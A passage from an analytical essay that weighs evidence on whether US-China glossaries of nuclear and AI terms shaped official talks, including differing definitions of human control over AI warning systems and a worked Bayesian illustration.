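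The readout mentions the official AI talks and the two countries' support for each other's UN resolutions on AI, but not the unofficial dialogue or the glossary. Governments rarely credit unofficial talks, so the omission is weak evidence. The wording is somewhat stronger evidence, because the readout refers to "human control" without the word "meaningful" and doesn't define it, although the two glossaries had just shown that the teams understood it differently.

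For example, suppose an AI warning system reports incoming missiles and recommends a counterattack. A president has six minutes to respond and approves the recommendation without being able to check it. Under the CISS definition, humans are probably in control, because a human confirmed the strike. The American glossary's definition requires an informed decision, and hers arguably wasn't. Negotiators who had read the glossaries might have addressed this difference or deliberately left it unresolved, but the published sentence is equally consistent with their never having read them.

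The Lima statement is only weak evidence that the glossary influenced the two governments, since American pressure might have been enough to produce it. As a rough illustration, someone might start with a 50% belief in that influence and think the statement was 60% likely if the glossary had influence and 50% likely if it didn't. Learning of the statement should then raise their belief only to about 55%. These numbers are invented, but the update stays small as long as the statement had a good chance of happening anyway. A memo showing that an official took the sentence from the dialogue would be much stronger evidence. No such document is public, and nothing else ties the statement to the glossary itself.

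### Why stalled talks don't prove failure

Agreeing on vocabulary did not lead China to negotiate. Pacific Forum (2022) says Beijing kept rejecting an official dialogue on strategic nuclear issues despite repeated American invitations. Official arms control talks briefly resumed in November 2023 and then stalled, according to Sensi's *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*. Official talks on AI seem to have lapsed between the May 2024 meeting in Geneva and the May 2026 agreement to start a new dialogue.

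China suspended the nuclear talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, not because of a dispute over the meaning of words, so the suspension does not count against the glossaries. China has also long argued that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first. A Chinese official can understand the word "verification" and still not want American inspectors at a missile base. The 2008 teams hoped to remove misunderstandings from exchanges that both countries wanted, and they never claimed that a glossary would persuade either country to talk.

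The gaps in official talks also meant that officials had few chances to use the glossaries and find out whether shared definitions helped. The unofficial meetings that continued are a better test, and their results were mixed. The Honolulu participants devoted most of a meeting to terminology, while the visitors to Beijing a year later still found no common framework.

Defenders of the glossaries can't rely too heavily on this argument, though. If successful talks count as evidence for a glossary but failed talks never count against it, no event could show that it was useless. Even successful talks may not show that a glossary helped, because governments that want better relations are more likely both to tolerate a joint glossary and to reach agreements.

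Better evidence wouldn't be very hard to get. Someone could interview the interpreters who worked at the official talks, or give two groups of negotiators the same Chinese text and let only one group use the glossary. The National Academies could also publish the impact reviews they say took place.
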